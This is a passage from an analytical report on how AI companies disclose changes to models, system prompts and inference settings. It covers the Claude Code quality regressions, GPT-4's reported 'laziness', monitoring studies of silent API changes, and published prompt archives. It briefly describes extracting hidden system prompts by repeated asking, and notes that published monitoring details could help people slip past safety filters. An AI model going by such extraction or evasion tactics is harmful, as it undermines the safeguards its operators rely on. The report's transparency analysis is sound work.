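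Even that log takes some skill to read. marckrenn warns that the same instruction can appear in several files, and that files can be renamed or split from one version to the next. By June, Piebald was tracking 515 separate prompts.

### Analyses by users

Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, filed the most ambitious outside analysis on GitHub on 2 April, three weeks before the postmortem. It drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. The analysis covered 6,852 sessions, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. Laurenzo found that Claude had gone from reading code before changing it to making edits first.

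The analysis blamed a change in how Anthropic handled the reasoning text. According to Paxton's summary in *Claude Code Lost Its Thinking Budget*, the share of reasoning hidden from users rose from 1.5% to 100% over about a week, and Claude's working habits got worse at the same time. benvanik (2026) posted a copy of the report in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with a note that Claude wrote it from a user's logs. The comparison had a weak baseline because, according to the note, Claude had deleted the January logs, leaving only summary data for the month when everything still worked.

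Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. He wrote that the stored transcripts no longer contained the reasoning, which had probably distorted the analysis. He offered two other explanations: on 9 February Anthropic had switched to adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason, and in early March it had lowered the default effort.

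The dates support only part of this account. The report dated a 67% drop in reasoning to late February, before the effort change and well before the other two changes in the postmortem. Adaptive thinking is the only proposed cause that came early enough. The report's author replied that the problem persisted with effort at maximum and adaptive thinking turned off. If so, neither of Cherny's explanations is enough. The 67% figure may also be a poor estimate, because users could no longer fully see the reasoning it measured.

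InfoQ concluded that the symptoms in Laurenzo's report "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes. That is fair for symptoms such as careless editing, but the reasoning bug was only a week old when Laurenzo filed the report, and Anthropic had not yet added the brevity line. Laurenzo also claimed that Anthropic varied the amount of reasoning with server load and gave subscribers about a tenth of the reasoning depth they had before. Nobody has confirmed this, and Anthropic again denied degrading its models on purpose.

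Adaptive thinking may also have been giving some tasks too little reasoning. Readers took another comment by bcherny to mean this, and asked whether it was a separate problem. The postmortem does not mention it.

Users were right that Claude Code had become worse, and the company's investigation eventually supported them, but they were much less successful at finding out why. Chaban's modest post identified a real cause after eight days because the changelog listed it. The changelog had no such entry for most of the decline examined in the analysis of 234,760 tool calls, which attributed the decline to a change that happened at the same time but, by Anthropic's account, affected only the display. A log that recorded the display and reasoning settings separately could have helped users distinguish the two.

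After the postmortem, a Reddit user quoted by InfoQ claimed that the brevity instructions were still in the prompt. The user objected to the words "short and concise", which are not the words Anthropic removed, and a prompt can contain more than one request to be brief. InfoQ argued that the user's workaround supported Anthropic's diagnosis because it succeeded, but a workaround can help without showing which instruction caused the problem. Comparing the extracted prompts from before and after 20 April would be a better test.

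### What an entry can tell a reader

The effort change was the easiest to understand. A reader who saw "high" become "medium" would know without testing that the model would reason less and probably do worse on hard problems. The reader could not tell from the log entry how much worse, and Anthropic itself misjudged how much users would mind.

The meaning of an effort level's name also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Week 22 · May 25–29, 2026* (2026) gives high as the default for Opus 4.8, while its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives medium for that later model, but this does not mean that Opus 5.5 reasons less. OpenAI has since renamed ChatGPT's Standard level to Medium and Extended to High. A log should therefore record the underlying value and the model it applies to. Cherny gave 85 as the value of medium effort on Opus 4.6, which is more informative than the word "medium", but only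 when compared with other values for the same model.

The brevity line was just as easy to read, but nothing in it suggested that the code would get worse. A reader on 16 April would have predicted shorter answers and might have welcomed them, given how much Opus 4.7 wrote. Anthropic discovered the drop in code quality by running the same tasks with and without the line. The drop was too small for one person to notice reliably in ordinary work.

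The same instruction can also help one model and hinder another. Months later, Anthropic removed most of Claude Code's system prompt because its Fable 5 models worked better with less of it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*. A log entry can at least show which models receive an instruction. Anthropic wrote the brevity instruction while preparing for Opus 4.7 but also applied it to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which a reader of the log could have noticed without testing anything. Anthropic has since told its developers to restrict such changes to the model they are meant for.

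The dates of prompt changes also matter because companies publish test scores for a model running with a particular prompt. InfoQ quoted one commenter who thought it deceptive to change the prompt afterwards without telling users. Anthropic promised to test every prompt change on each model and to make such changes easier to review internally, but it did not promise to list them in the public changelog.

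The reasoning bug would have appeared in a log only as a new version of the program, described as the harmless saving Anthropic intended. The people and programs that reviewed the change missed the bug even though they had the code. When Anthropic later gave the faulty change to its review tool, Opus 4.6 missed the bug and Opus 4.7 found it, but only with access to the related code. Logging the assembled input for a few sample conversations, as xAI could have done in July 2025, would have exposed the bug only if one of the samples included an hour's break and several turns afterwards.

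A log entry on 26 March could still have helped people look for the cause. Someone whose old sessions had started losing earlier information at the end of March would have seen that the handling of old reasoning had just changed, and could have tried the same task in a new session.

Claude Code's users also had an advantage over ChatGPT's because they had the program itself. They could hash the file and compare it with a log, or run an old version beside the new one. The instruction to discard earlier reasoning was part of each request that left their computers, so anyone who recorded those requests should have seen it on every turn. Version 2.1.111 added a setting that saves the full text of every request, including the system prompt. Anthropic released it on 16 April, six days after fixing the bug and the same day it added the brevity line.

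## How well users detect a change

Users were right when they complained about Claude Code in 2026, and about the GPT-4o sycophancy update, the Grok prompt edits and the faults on Claude's servers in 2025. These cases probably overstate how well users detect changes. With a few exceptions, such as the cut to ChatGPT's thinking times in January 2026, the public knows of such episodes because users complained and the company then found a cause. Complaints are soon forgotten when the company finds no cause, and a change that nobody notices produces no complaint to investigate.

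### The "lazy" GPT-4 of late 2023

OpenAI denied that GPT-4 had declined a few days before Chen, Zaharia and Zou published their measurements in July 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"* quotes Peter Welinder of OpenAI, who wrote on 13 July that each new version was smarter than the one before. He hypothesized that people who use the model more heavily "start noticing issues" they had not seen before. He asked for examples of worse answers and attributed one he received to a bug. OpenAI had moved API users to new weights two weeks earlier, so Welinder was denying only that the model had declined, not that it had changed.

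The complaints returned that autumn, after OpenAI had released a preview of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, in November. Users said that ChatGPT had become lazy. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reports that some noticed it refusing to complete tasks after Thanksgiving, which fell on 23 November. On 8 December OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's account on X: "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional". It added that model behaviour can be unpredictable and that it was looking into a fix. (Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, attributes the post to Altman.)

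Some readers took this to mean that a model nobody had touched was behaving differently, and one asked OpenAI how that was possible. According to Search Engine Roundtable, OpenAI clarified that the model had not changed itself, but that only some prompts might give worse results, and customers and employees could take a long time to notice. On that reading, the 11 November update itself could have caused the change, and people had needed up to four weeks to see its effects. The Decoder pointed to programming benchmarks on which GPT-4 Turbo solved fewer problems than before, often only at the second attempt. The results were consistent with the complaints, although the benchmarks did not measure how often the model refused to finish a task.

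Another theory was that the model was doing less work because it was December. ChatGPT's system prompt contains the date, and a model trained on human writing might have learned that people get less done before the holidays. Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested this on GPT-4 Turbo through the API. He gave it the same programming task with a May date or a December date in the system prompt, and collected 477 answers for each. According to Willison (2023), the mean length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5% (p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷).

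Random variation is a poor explanation for that difference, but CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing it. Their failures are hard to interpret without their sample sizes. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 630, so a repeat would need about 140 answers per date to have an 80% chance of a significant result. With 50 per date, the chance would be below 40%.

Even if the effect was real, it explains little. Lynch compared only two months, so his test cannot show that winter was the reason. Some of the complaints also date from November, which he did not test. And shortening an answer by 5% is a much smaller change than refusing to give one.

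OpenAI responded with an updated GPT-4 Turbo preview, which it announced in *New embedding models and API updates* (25 January 2024). According to CIO Dive, OpenAI said that the preview completed tasks such as writing code more thoroughly and was meant to reduce "laziness". In early February Altman said that GPT-4 should now be much less lazy. OpenAI had therefore accepted that the problem was real, at least in the preview, but it does not appear to have published a cause. Users were probably reacting late to a real change, although this is the most famous case of complaints about a supposedly unchanged model.

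A log would have pointed people to the entry for 11 November and, if no entry followed it, ruled out a secret downgrade in December. If the December theory was right and the date in the prompt made the answers shorter, the log would still have shown no change, because a hash of the prompt's template leaves out the date.

### Rising standards

Welinder's hypothesis went largely untested until Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined it in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using only models with fixed versions. They analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one, call a tie or say that both are bad.

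Within the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, and the share rose in all of them, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. Voters who picked a winner in 2024 chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start, so voters could still tell better answers from worse ones but more often found neither good enough.

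Welinder was partly right. Among people voting in the same month, those with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than those with fewer. But newcomers were also getting harsher, which heavy use of one product can't explain. For each month later that a person arrived, the chance that their first recorded vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points. Newcomers had probably used better chatbots elsewhere and expected more, although Chen, Zheng and Zhu had no record of what else the voters had used.

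This drift is large enough to mislead a company that tracks satisfaction with one model. Seventeen of the eighteen models with the most votes appeared to get significantly worse. After the researchers subtracted the trend measured on other models, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. But the drift is too slow to explain a sudden surge of complaints. Over the four weeks between OpenAI's update and its statement in 2023, the drift would have added less than two points.

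The study also shows why someone might want proof that a model has not changed. It has only the vendors' word that its dated models are fixed, and the company serving a fixed model can still change the prompt or the settings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu checked for such changes by looking at answer length, and found that standards rose by 1.16 points a month even for pairs whose answers kept a stable length. This check is reasonable, but a complete log would have been better evidence because answers can get worse without getting longer or shorter.

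### When no entry means no change

If a log doesn't record every kind of change, a period without entries isn't evidence that nothing changed. OpenAI's December 2023 statement was about "the model", so it would have been true even if the company had rewritten ChatGPT's system prompt a week earlier. A log of weights alone would also have missed the change that *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found in a pinned Claude model. Even at the highest effort setting, the model later produced only about 80% as much reasoning as it had in June 2026.

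Outsiders would also need a way to check that the log is complete. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine API providers and found nothing that would let an outsider verify that the model being served is the one described in the company's safety documents.

A log of every configuration change would rarely be empty. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) studied system_fingerprint, a code that OpenAI's older API returns with each answer to identify the server configuration. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names. The name with the fewest codes, a snapshot from May 2024, returned 37, and the undated name gpt-4.1 returned 223. No single code accounted for more than 18.8% of a model's answers, so many configurations were answering in rotation under each name.

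These fingerprint codes are a poor guide to whether answers will match. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) recorded 19 different codes in one day of tests on OpenAI's API. Pairs of answers with the same code had an agreement score of 0.854, compared with 0.884 for pairs with different codes. In another test in the paper, 22 of 100 identical requests produced a different ranking when repeated, although the model name had not changed and the fingerprint field was empty both times.

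A company with a complete log could therefore seldom say that nothing had changed, only that the weights, prompt and inference settings had stayed the same while the serving code had changed many times. That would usually be enough for a user who suspects a secret switch to a cheaper model, but not for Claude's users in August 2025, when the serving code was the problem.

### Changes that nobody reported

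To find changes without relying on complaints, researchers have to question a model repeatedly and compare the answers. An early study of this kind, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), looked for differences between companies. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models. Meta had published the weights of all four, so the researchers could run the originals themselves for comparison.

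Eleven of the 31 endpoints gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's weights. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. Only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that would alter the output. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang cofounded Together AI.

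The test compares how much answers differ between two sources with how much they differ within each. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, its typical detection rate for alterations such as compressed weights was 77.4%. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test caught compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and that ordinary differences in serving software could cause false alarms. The count of eleven could therefore be too low or too high. It also covers a single summer, so it doesn't show changes over time.

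*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured changes over time. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to its most likely tokens, and these numbers carry much more information than the chosen token alone. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and asked for one token in reply. They compared the average log probabilities from each set of 24 replies with those from the next 24.

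In the laboratory, the method could distinguish a model from a copy that had undergone one step of fine-tuning or lost about a thousandth of its weights. A year of hourly checks on one model would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices. But on live services, its measurements fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, partly because each request shares a chip with other people's requests. The researchers therefore set a much less sensitive alarm, which went off only when the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

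The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. The table gives the total time they watched each company's endpoints, so two endpoints watched for six months each count as one year.

| Company | Suspected changes | Years watched | Changes per year | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
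| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 19 |
| Crusoe, Hyperbolic and DeepSeek | 1 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 13 |
| All | 37 | 42.8 | 0.86 | 189 |

On average, an endpoint had a suspected change about every 14 months, but the rate varied widely. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with open weights. OpenAI's endpoints had none, although they would have had about six at the average rate. Users can download an open-weight model and keep it unchanged, but those who rent it from a host have no assurance that it will stay the same.

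Whether these changes were unannounced is less certain. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Fireworks and xAI did not answer. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

In a follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a test that needs only the text of the answers, because most APIs do not return log probabilities. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, so that even a tiny change in the model can make it choose the same one every time. They checked 53 inexpensive endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or 2.4 per endpoint per year. At least one of the eight had a public notice. Together AI's changelog showed that on 29 January the company had redirected requests for a Mistral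 model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion.

A change can be hard to tell from ordinary variation in a model's output. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) monitored the open model Kimi K2 as served by several companies in November 2025. The version from Moonshot, which made the model, never triggered an alarm, but the one from DeepInfra triggered one at almost every check. The following month, the host Parasail confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a move to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The same system had trouble with a small change to an inference setting, needing 18 checks to detect that the researchers had lowered the temperature of their own test model from 0.7 to 0.6.

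### Common changes, uncertain harm

These studies support the view that the well-known cases are a small and unusual sample of all changes. Monitoring of 189 endpoints found 37 suspected changes in a few months, even with an alarm set to ignore small ones, so a history based on complaints must miss many. The well-known cases therefore understate how much a log would help people who rent open models detect changes.

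The evidence that most changes are harmless applies only to OpenAI's servers. The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129 different codes in two months of 2026, but its log probabilities had shown no detectable shift between June and December 2025. The periods don't overlap, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of these server changes hardly affect the output. A complete log would contain many entries for such changes.

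One paper, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), reports contrary evidence about the same snapshot. It used the snapshot to judge other AI agents and measured how strongly the snapshot's preferences shaped theirs. The effect averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the test software could also produce exact zeros. The paper says the procedure was identical, but nobody else has confirmed the result.

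Nobody has measured how much harm was done by the changes at hosts of open models. One of the 37 changes was probably only a superficial one in how Chutes converted tokens into text, but replacing a Mistral model with another twice its size could easily have broken somebody's software. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between how much an endpoint's answers differed from those of other versions and how much its score on programming problems differed (R² = 0.392). A detectable change is therefore a weak guide to lost quality. The absence of complaints is no better a guide, as the cut to ChatGPT's Extended thinking showed.

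None of this research covers the chat apps, where most of the famous episodes took place. The 189 endpoints were all APIs, and none belonged to Anthropic or Google. An app adds its own system prompt, router and memories, and it does not return log probabilities. Silent changes could be much more frequent in apps than in APIs, and ordinary users still do most of the detecting. A configuration log would improve detection most in the apps, though no data show by how much.

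Monitoring can already detect many changes in the APIs for a few cents. A log would also show which part changed, information that Lambda and Nebius declined to give when asked. Users would also be less likely to lose access to a log than to a monitoring method. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to reject requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when they came through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies, so one-token checks by that route stopped working.

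## Records that companies already publish

Besides monitoring and complaints, people can learn of a change from records that companies publish. OpenAI publishes release notes, Anthropic publishes system prompts, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice have to give their system prompts to a regulator. A configuration log would be useful only for the information it added to these records.

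### OpenAI's release notes

OpenAI's Model Release Notes go back to July 2024. The entry for 12 August that year begins with the stock phrase "Bug fixes and performance improvements", in quotation marks. OpenAI wrote that it had updated GPT-4o and that users tended to prefer the new version. It said it wanted to tell them exactly how the responses differed but was still researching how to measure and describe such differences. This was probably true, since a preference test shows which of two models people like better but not why. OpenAI relied on the same kind of test when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o eight months later. For a November 2024 update to GPT-4o mini, it listed only the users who would get it.

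In its full account of the sycophancy episode, published on 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to announce even "subtle" updates to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations. Willison (2025) was pleased that users were "finally going to get release notes". The table shows how OpenAI handled six later changes.

| Change | How OpenAI announced it | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's system prompt, May 2025 | Release note of 12 May | The text |
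| New o4-mini snapshot, around the start of June 2025 | Release note of 6 June, when withdrawing it | The snapshot's name and start date |
| GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt, January 2026 | Release note of 22 January | The text |
| GPT-5.2's thinking times, January and February 2026 | Release note of 4 February, up to 25 days late | The values |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, February 2026 | Release note of 10 February | Which part of the configuration changed |
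| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Blog post of 6 August | An entry in the Model Release Notes |

OpenAI broke the promise within five weeks, when it deployed a new snapshot of o4-mini without announcing it. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of responses. Less than a week later, OpenAI's automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags, and the company disclosed the snapshot and its withdrawal in the same two-line notice. If the monitoring had found nothing, users might never have heard of the change. A hash-only log would have shown the new weights a few days earlier, and on 6 June it would have shown whether OpenAI had restored the old ones.

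The January 2026 entry is better because its title, "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update", identifies the part that changed. OpenAI wrote that the model would be more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context. But ChatGPT's old instruction to "match the user's vibe" would also fit that description. Without the prompt's text, nobody could check whether a similar line had returned.

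Some entries contain information that no hash could provide. On 16 March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…", a change that any user could check within a day. OpenAI now also announces changes that it considers minor. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) quotes Altman on the February update: "Not a huge change, but hopefully you find it a little better."

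OpenAI has mostly neglected the promise about limitations. When it updated ChatGPT's voice mode in June 2025, it did warn that sound quality might drop slightly and that users might hear noises resembling adverts or background music. But the Model Release Notes contain no comparable list for any of the updates in the table.

The Model Release Notes are also incomplete. They have no entries for the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, and the entry for GPT-5 has no date. Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization* reported that GPT-5.5 Instant was replacing GPT-5.3 Instant as the default for everyone. GPT-5.5 Instant first appears in the release notes in the entry for 28 May 2026, when OpenAI updated it.

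OpenAI announced these changes elsewhere, so they were not silent, but a user would have to know where to look. OpenAI's blog post *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the August 2026 change as bringing more reliable facts and more focused answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users*, the update did not apply to ChatGPT Work or Codex, OpenAI's products for office tasks and programming. One name therefore covered two versions of the model, and a log with a separate line for each product would have made this obvious.

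OpenAI covers the ChatGPT app on a separate page, *ChatGPT release notes*. On 7 October 2026 it announced there that ordinary chats would use GPT-6 Sol on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and GPT-6 Luna on Free and Go, the cheapest plans, which is a useful record of routing. On 16 October it announced faster responses from GPT-6 Pro but did not say whether they came from faster servers or less reasoning. On 26 October, in an entry about a new model called GPT-6.1 Terra, it mentioned that a preset might give some users Terra at medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. This changes both the weights and the inference settings, and OpenAI put the notice after the instructions for selecting the model.

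OpenAI also has a central release notes page for all its products. The Filipino version, *Mga note ng pag-release*, labels each entry by product. The entries for 10 to 13 November 2026 cover topics such as a payment wallet, changes of email address and the retirement of an old voice mode, and none mentions a prompt or a reasoning setting.

### Edits to old entries

OpenAI can edit its release notes without showing that they changed, and it has done so at least once. The entry dated 29 April 2025, about the withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o, links to the full explanation that OpenAI published on 2 May, so it must have been edited at least three days after its date. The edit helped readers, but the page doesn't mark it and shows only how long ago OpenAI last updated the page as a whole.

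The date on a release notes entry doesn't prove when the entry was published. On 27 March 2025, Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, complained that the release notes for a significant upgrade were "limited to a single tweet". The Model Release Notes now have a detailed entry with that date. OpenAI may have added it after Willison wrote, or Willison may have overlooked it. With a configuration log, anyone who had saved that day's tree head could have checked whether the entry was already there.

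Even ordinary tidying is hard to distinguish from concealment. In the ChatGPT release notes, an entry of 29 October 2026 about usage limits appears twice, word for word. OpenAI could delete the copy and nobody would mind, but it could delete an embarrassing entry in the same way. An append-only log would not allow either deletion.

### Anthropic's published prompts

On 26 August 2024 Alex Albert of Anthropic announced that the company would log changes to the default system prompts of Claude's website and mobile apps, according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*. The published log has a dated prompt for each model, and later dated versions where Anthropic revised the prompt without releasing a new model. Its oldest prompts are from July 2024, so Anthropic must have added them retrospectively.

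This record comes close to a readable log of the parts it covers. On 19 November 2025, Anthropic added a passage to the prompts of two existing models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, telling Claude that it needn't apologise to people who are unnecessarily rude. Five days later Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, quoted the passage and gave the date of the change. OpenAI's personality update two months later was a similar edit, but ChatGPT's users got only a description of the new wording.

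The archive leaves out a good deal. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it published the main prompt but not the text describing tools such as web search, so Willison (2025) had to rely on a leak for that part in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*. The archive also excludes the API, Claude Code and Cowork, another Anthropic application. An unofficial record kept by marckrenn fills part of the gap for Claude Code, listing prompts and feature flags (switches that turn parts of the program on or off).

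Anthropic has since acknowledged a larger omission. In April 2026, its *System Prompts* was a single page with changes marked in bold. By September, the company had split it into an index and a page for each model. One version of the index, *System prompts*, described the contents only as the core system prompts for Claude's website and apps. A newer version adds that, for current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, used in "some chats with web search turned off", and that other chats use versions it does not publish. Anthropic did not date this addition, so readers can't tell whether most people ever got the published prompt or, if they did, when that changed.

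The prompts themselves have dates, but Anthropic could still remove or alter an old one. Willison recorded a change to Haiku 4.5's prompt on 19 November 2025, but his September 2026 description of the same model's page mentioned only the original prompt of 15 October 2025 and an update of 18 January 2026. Willison most likely left out the November version for brevity. But if it had disappeared from the page, someone would need an old copy to prove that it had been there.

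### How outsiders compare versions

Because Anthropic publishes the full text of its system prompts, outsiders can find changes that it did not announce. Breunig (2025) had suspected that many odd instructions in the Claude 3.7 prompt were hot-fixes, or quick, temporary remedies for known mistakes, and reports in *Comparing system prompts across Claude versions* that all of them were gone from the Claude 4 prompt. Breunig asked the new model how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry", a question that many language models had got wrong, and it answered correctly. Anthropic had presumably trained the correct behaviour into the weights. In such a case, a readable log of prompts would show that the instruction had been removed, but not where the behaviour now came from.

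In April 2026, Willison (2026) turned the archive into a version history using Git, which xAI's repository also uses. *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* gives each saved version the date Anthropic assigned to the prompt, so it makes versions easy to compare but does not independently confirm the dates. An improved version from September checks Anthropic's pages once a day, which provides some evidence of when a text appeared from then on, to within about a day. Anyone who keeps a copy can also look for later alterations.

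In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) used that improved version to compare the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and found a long new section that forbids Claude to reproduce lyrics or draw well-known characters. News had broken days earlier that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. Willison also searched every earlier prompt on record and found that none had linked to another organisation's website. The new prompt had three such links, all to advice on reducing the harm from drugs.

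The new section contained an example that was easier to test than most passages. In it, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl. When Willison sent the same request, Claude replied in almost exactly the words of the example. This is good evidence that the published passage was in the live prompt, unless Anthropic had also used the example in training.

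Comparing published prompts can also mislead if part of a prompt is missing. Anthropic's published prompt for Fable 5 told Claude to give an abusive user one warning before ending the conversation, but the prompt for Fable 5.1 omits that instruction. Willison had another company's model, GPT-5.6 Luna, summarise the differences, and it listed the procedure as replaced. But when he asked Fable 5.1 about ending conversations, it described detailed rules and attributed them to a separate block of instructions added after the core prompt. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, although this one fits Anthropic's admission that it does not publish everything. If that account is right, Anthropic had kept a warning procedure in a block missing from the published archive. A log would prevent this mistake only if it had an entry, even just a hash, for every block.

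### Eight companies and the European regulator

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies and found that only Anthropic and xAI disclosed system prompts for their most advanced products. Disclosure has worsened since then, mainly because xAI stopped updating its repository.

| Company | November 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chat prompts, with dated versions | The same, with unpublished versions for many chats |
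| xAI | Five kinds of prompt | No sign of updates for about a year |
| OpenAI | None | None for ChatGPT; Codex prompts are public |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | None | No known change |

By April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts of its chat products. OpenAI does publish the prompts of its coding tool, the Codex command-line program, so people could read the instruction about goblins. Anthropic keeps the source of its own coding tool, Claude Code, closed.

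The EU asks for more than most of these companies publish. Companies can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 7.1 of the code's safety and security chapter covers the Model Report, a document about an individual model. According to the Future of Life Institute's quotation of the measure, signatories must provide the system prompt and specify the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them, and the topics on which it should refuse.

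The report goes to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models, and not to the public, so it would not have directly helped a ChatGPT user who wondered about the January 2026 personality update. Measure 7.1 also calls for the prompt itself but not a history of its edits. Filing could still make a hash-only log more credible, because if a company published the hash of each prompt and gave the text to the AI Office, officials could confirm that the two matched without making the text public.

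*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, by Chan of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes a different kind of public record. A model specification, or spec, describes how a company intends its models to behave, and by Chan's count only OpenAI and Anthropic have published one. Chan wants companies to test each intended behaviour before release, keep measuring it afterwards, and collect reports of serious violations in one place. Chan also wants them to describe the processes that keep a model to its spec, such as protection against unauthorised prompt edits.

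A configuration log shows that something changed, and the regular tests in these reports might also show that the model had begun to flatter people more. If a score drops between two reports, readers can investigate much more easily when they know what the company changed in between. Chan warns, however, that a difference such as that between 95% and 98% adherence may mean little, and that companies might make their specs vaguer to improve their scores.

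Chan also suggests that companies consider hardware-signed attestation, in which the server's hardware signs a record of what it is running, so that outsiders could verify that the live prompt matches the published one. This check is the core of an enforced log. It could slow the service down, and Chan thinks a company might accept the slowdown more readily if its competitors did the same. Chan cites Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 as an example of the danger and attributes them to an unauthorised prompt change. According to xAI, the company deployed that update itself, so attestation would have helped mainly by exposing the difference between the live prompt and the one in the repository.

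OpenAI documents its spec, the Model Spec, more carefully than its prompts, publishing the full text and a changelog, although the spec and the model can each change without the other. Mowshowitz had already covered an earlier version of the spec in depth. Even so, his review of the new version, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), relied on a specially made comparison of the two. The comparison showed many passages that OpenAI had moved or reworded, often piecemeal. A readable log would need to display such differences automatically.

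### Reasons not to publish, and the replies

One reason for companies to keep parts of a configuration secret is that disclosure can help attackers. Chan gives the example of a list of the measurements a company monitors, which could help someone get past its safety filters. Publishing prompts carries a smaller risk of the same kind. Anthropic's instruction about lyrics mentions people who paste in a song line by line and claim to have written it. A reader who learns that Anthropic has anticipated this trick may try another.

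Disclosure can also let competitors copy a company's work. In July 2025 OpenAI introduced study mode, which makes ChatGPT guide students towards an answer instead of giving it to them. OpenAI had developed the instructions with teachers and education experts, and Willison observed that the company had created the feature just by writing a system prompt. Training methods are even more valuable, and Chan accepts that companies may be unable to publish the details that matter most.

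A third problem is gaming. If OpenAI published the exact rule ChatGPT uses to reroute sensitive messages, some users would reword their messages to avoid it, perhaps including the people it is meant to protect. Companies could also game a log by moving awkward instructions from a published prompt into an unpublished block. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this with its rules for ending conversations, but the archive would have looked the same if it had.

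The usual argument against keeping prompts secret is that they leak anyway. Willison extracted the study mode prompt on the day it launched by asking for it in several ways, and he got the same text each time. Attackers can do this too, so secrecy mainly disadvantages people who don't know how or don't have the time. Anthropic has published its core prompts for more than two years, which suggests that it finds the drawbacks acceptable.

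That reply is weaker for the rest of the configuration, because nobody can extract a safety filter or a router's classifier by asking a chatbot to print it. Leaked prompts can also be hard to confirm. In August 2025 Tommy Hughes extracted what appeared to be a hidden prompt that OpenAI adds to GPT-5 in the API. The text included a default level of detail of 3 out of 10 and the cryptic line "Juice: 64". Willison confirmed that the model received the date from somewhere and that it described its own level of detail as about 3 out of 10, but could not verify the full text. As a paying developer, Willison wanted to know everything that OpenAI fed into the model.

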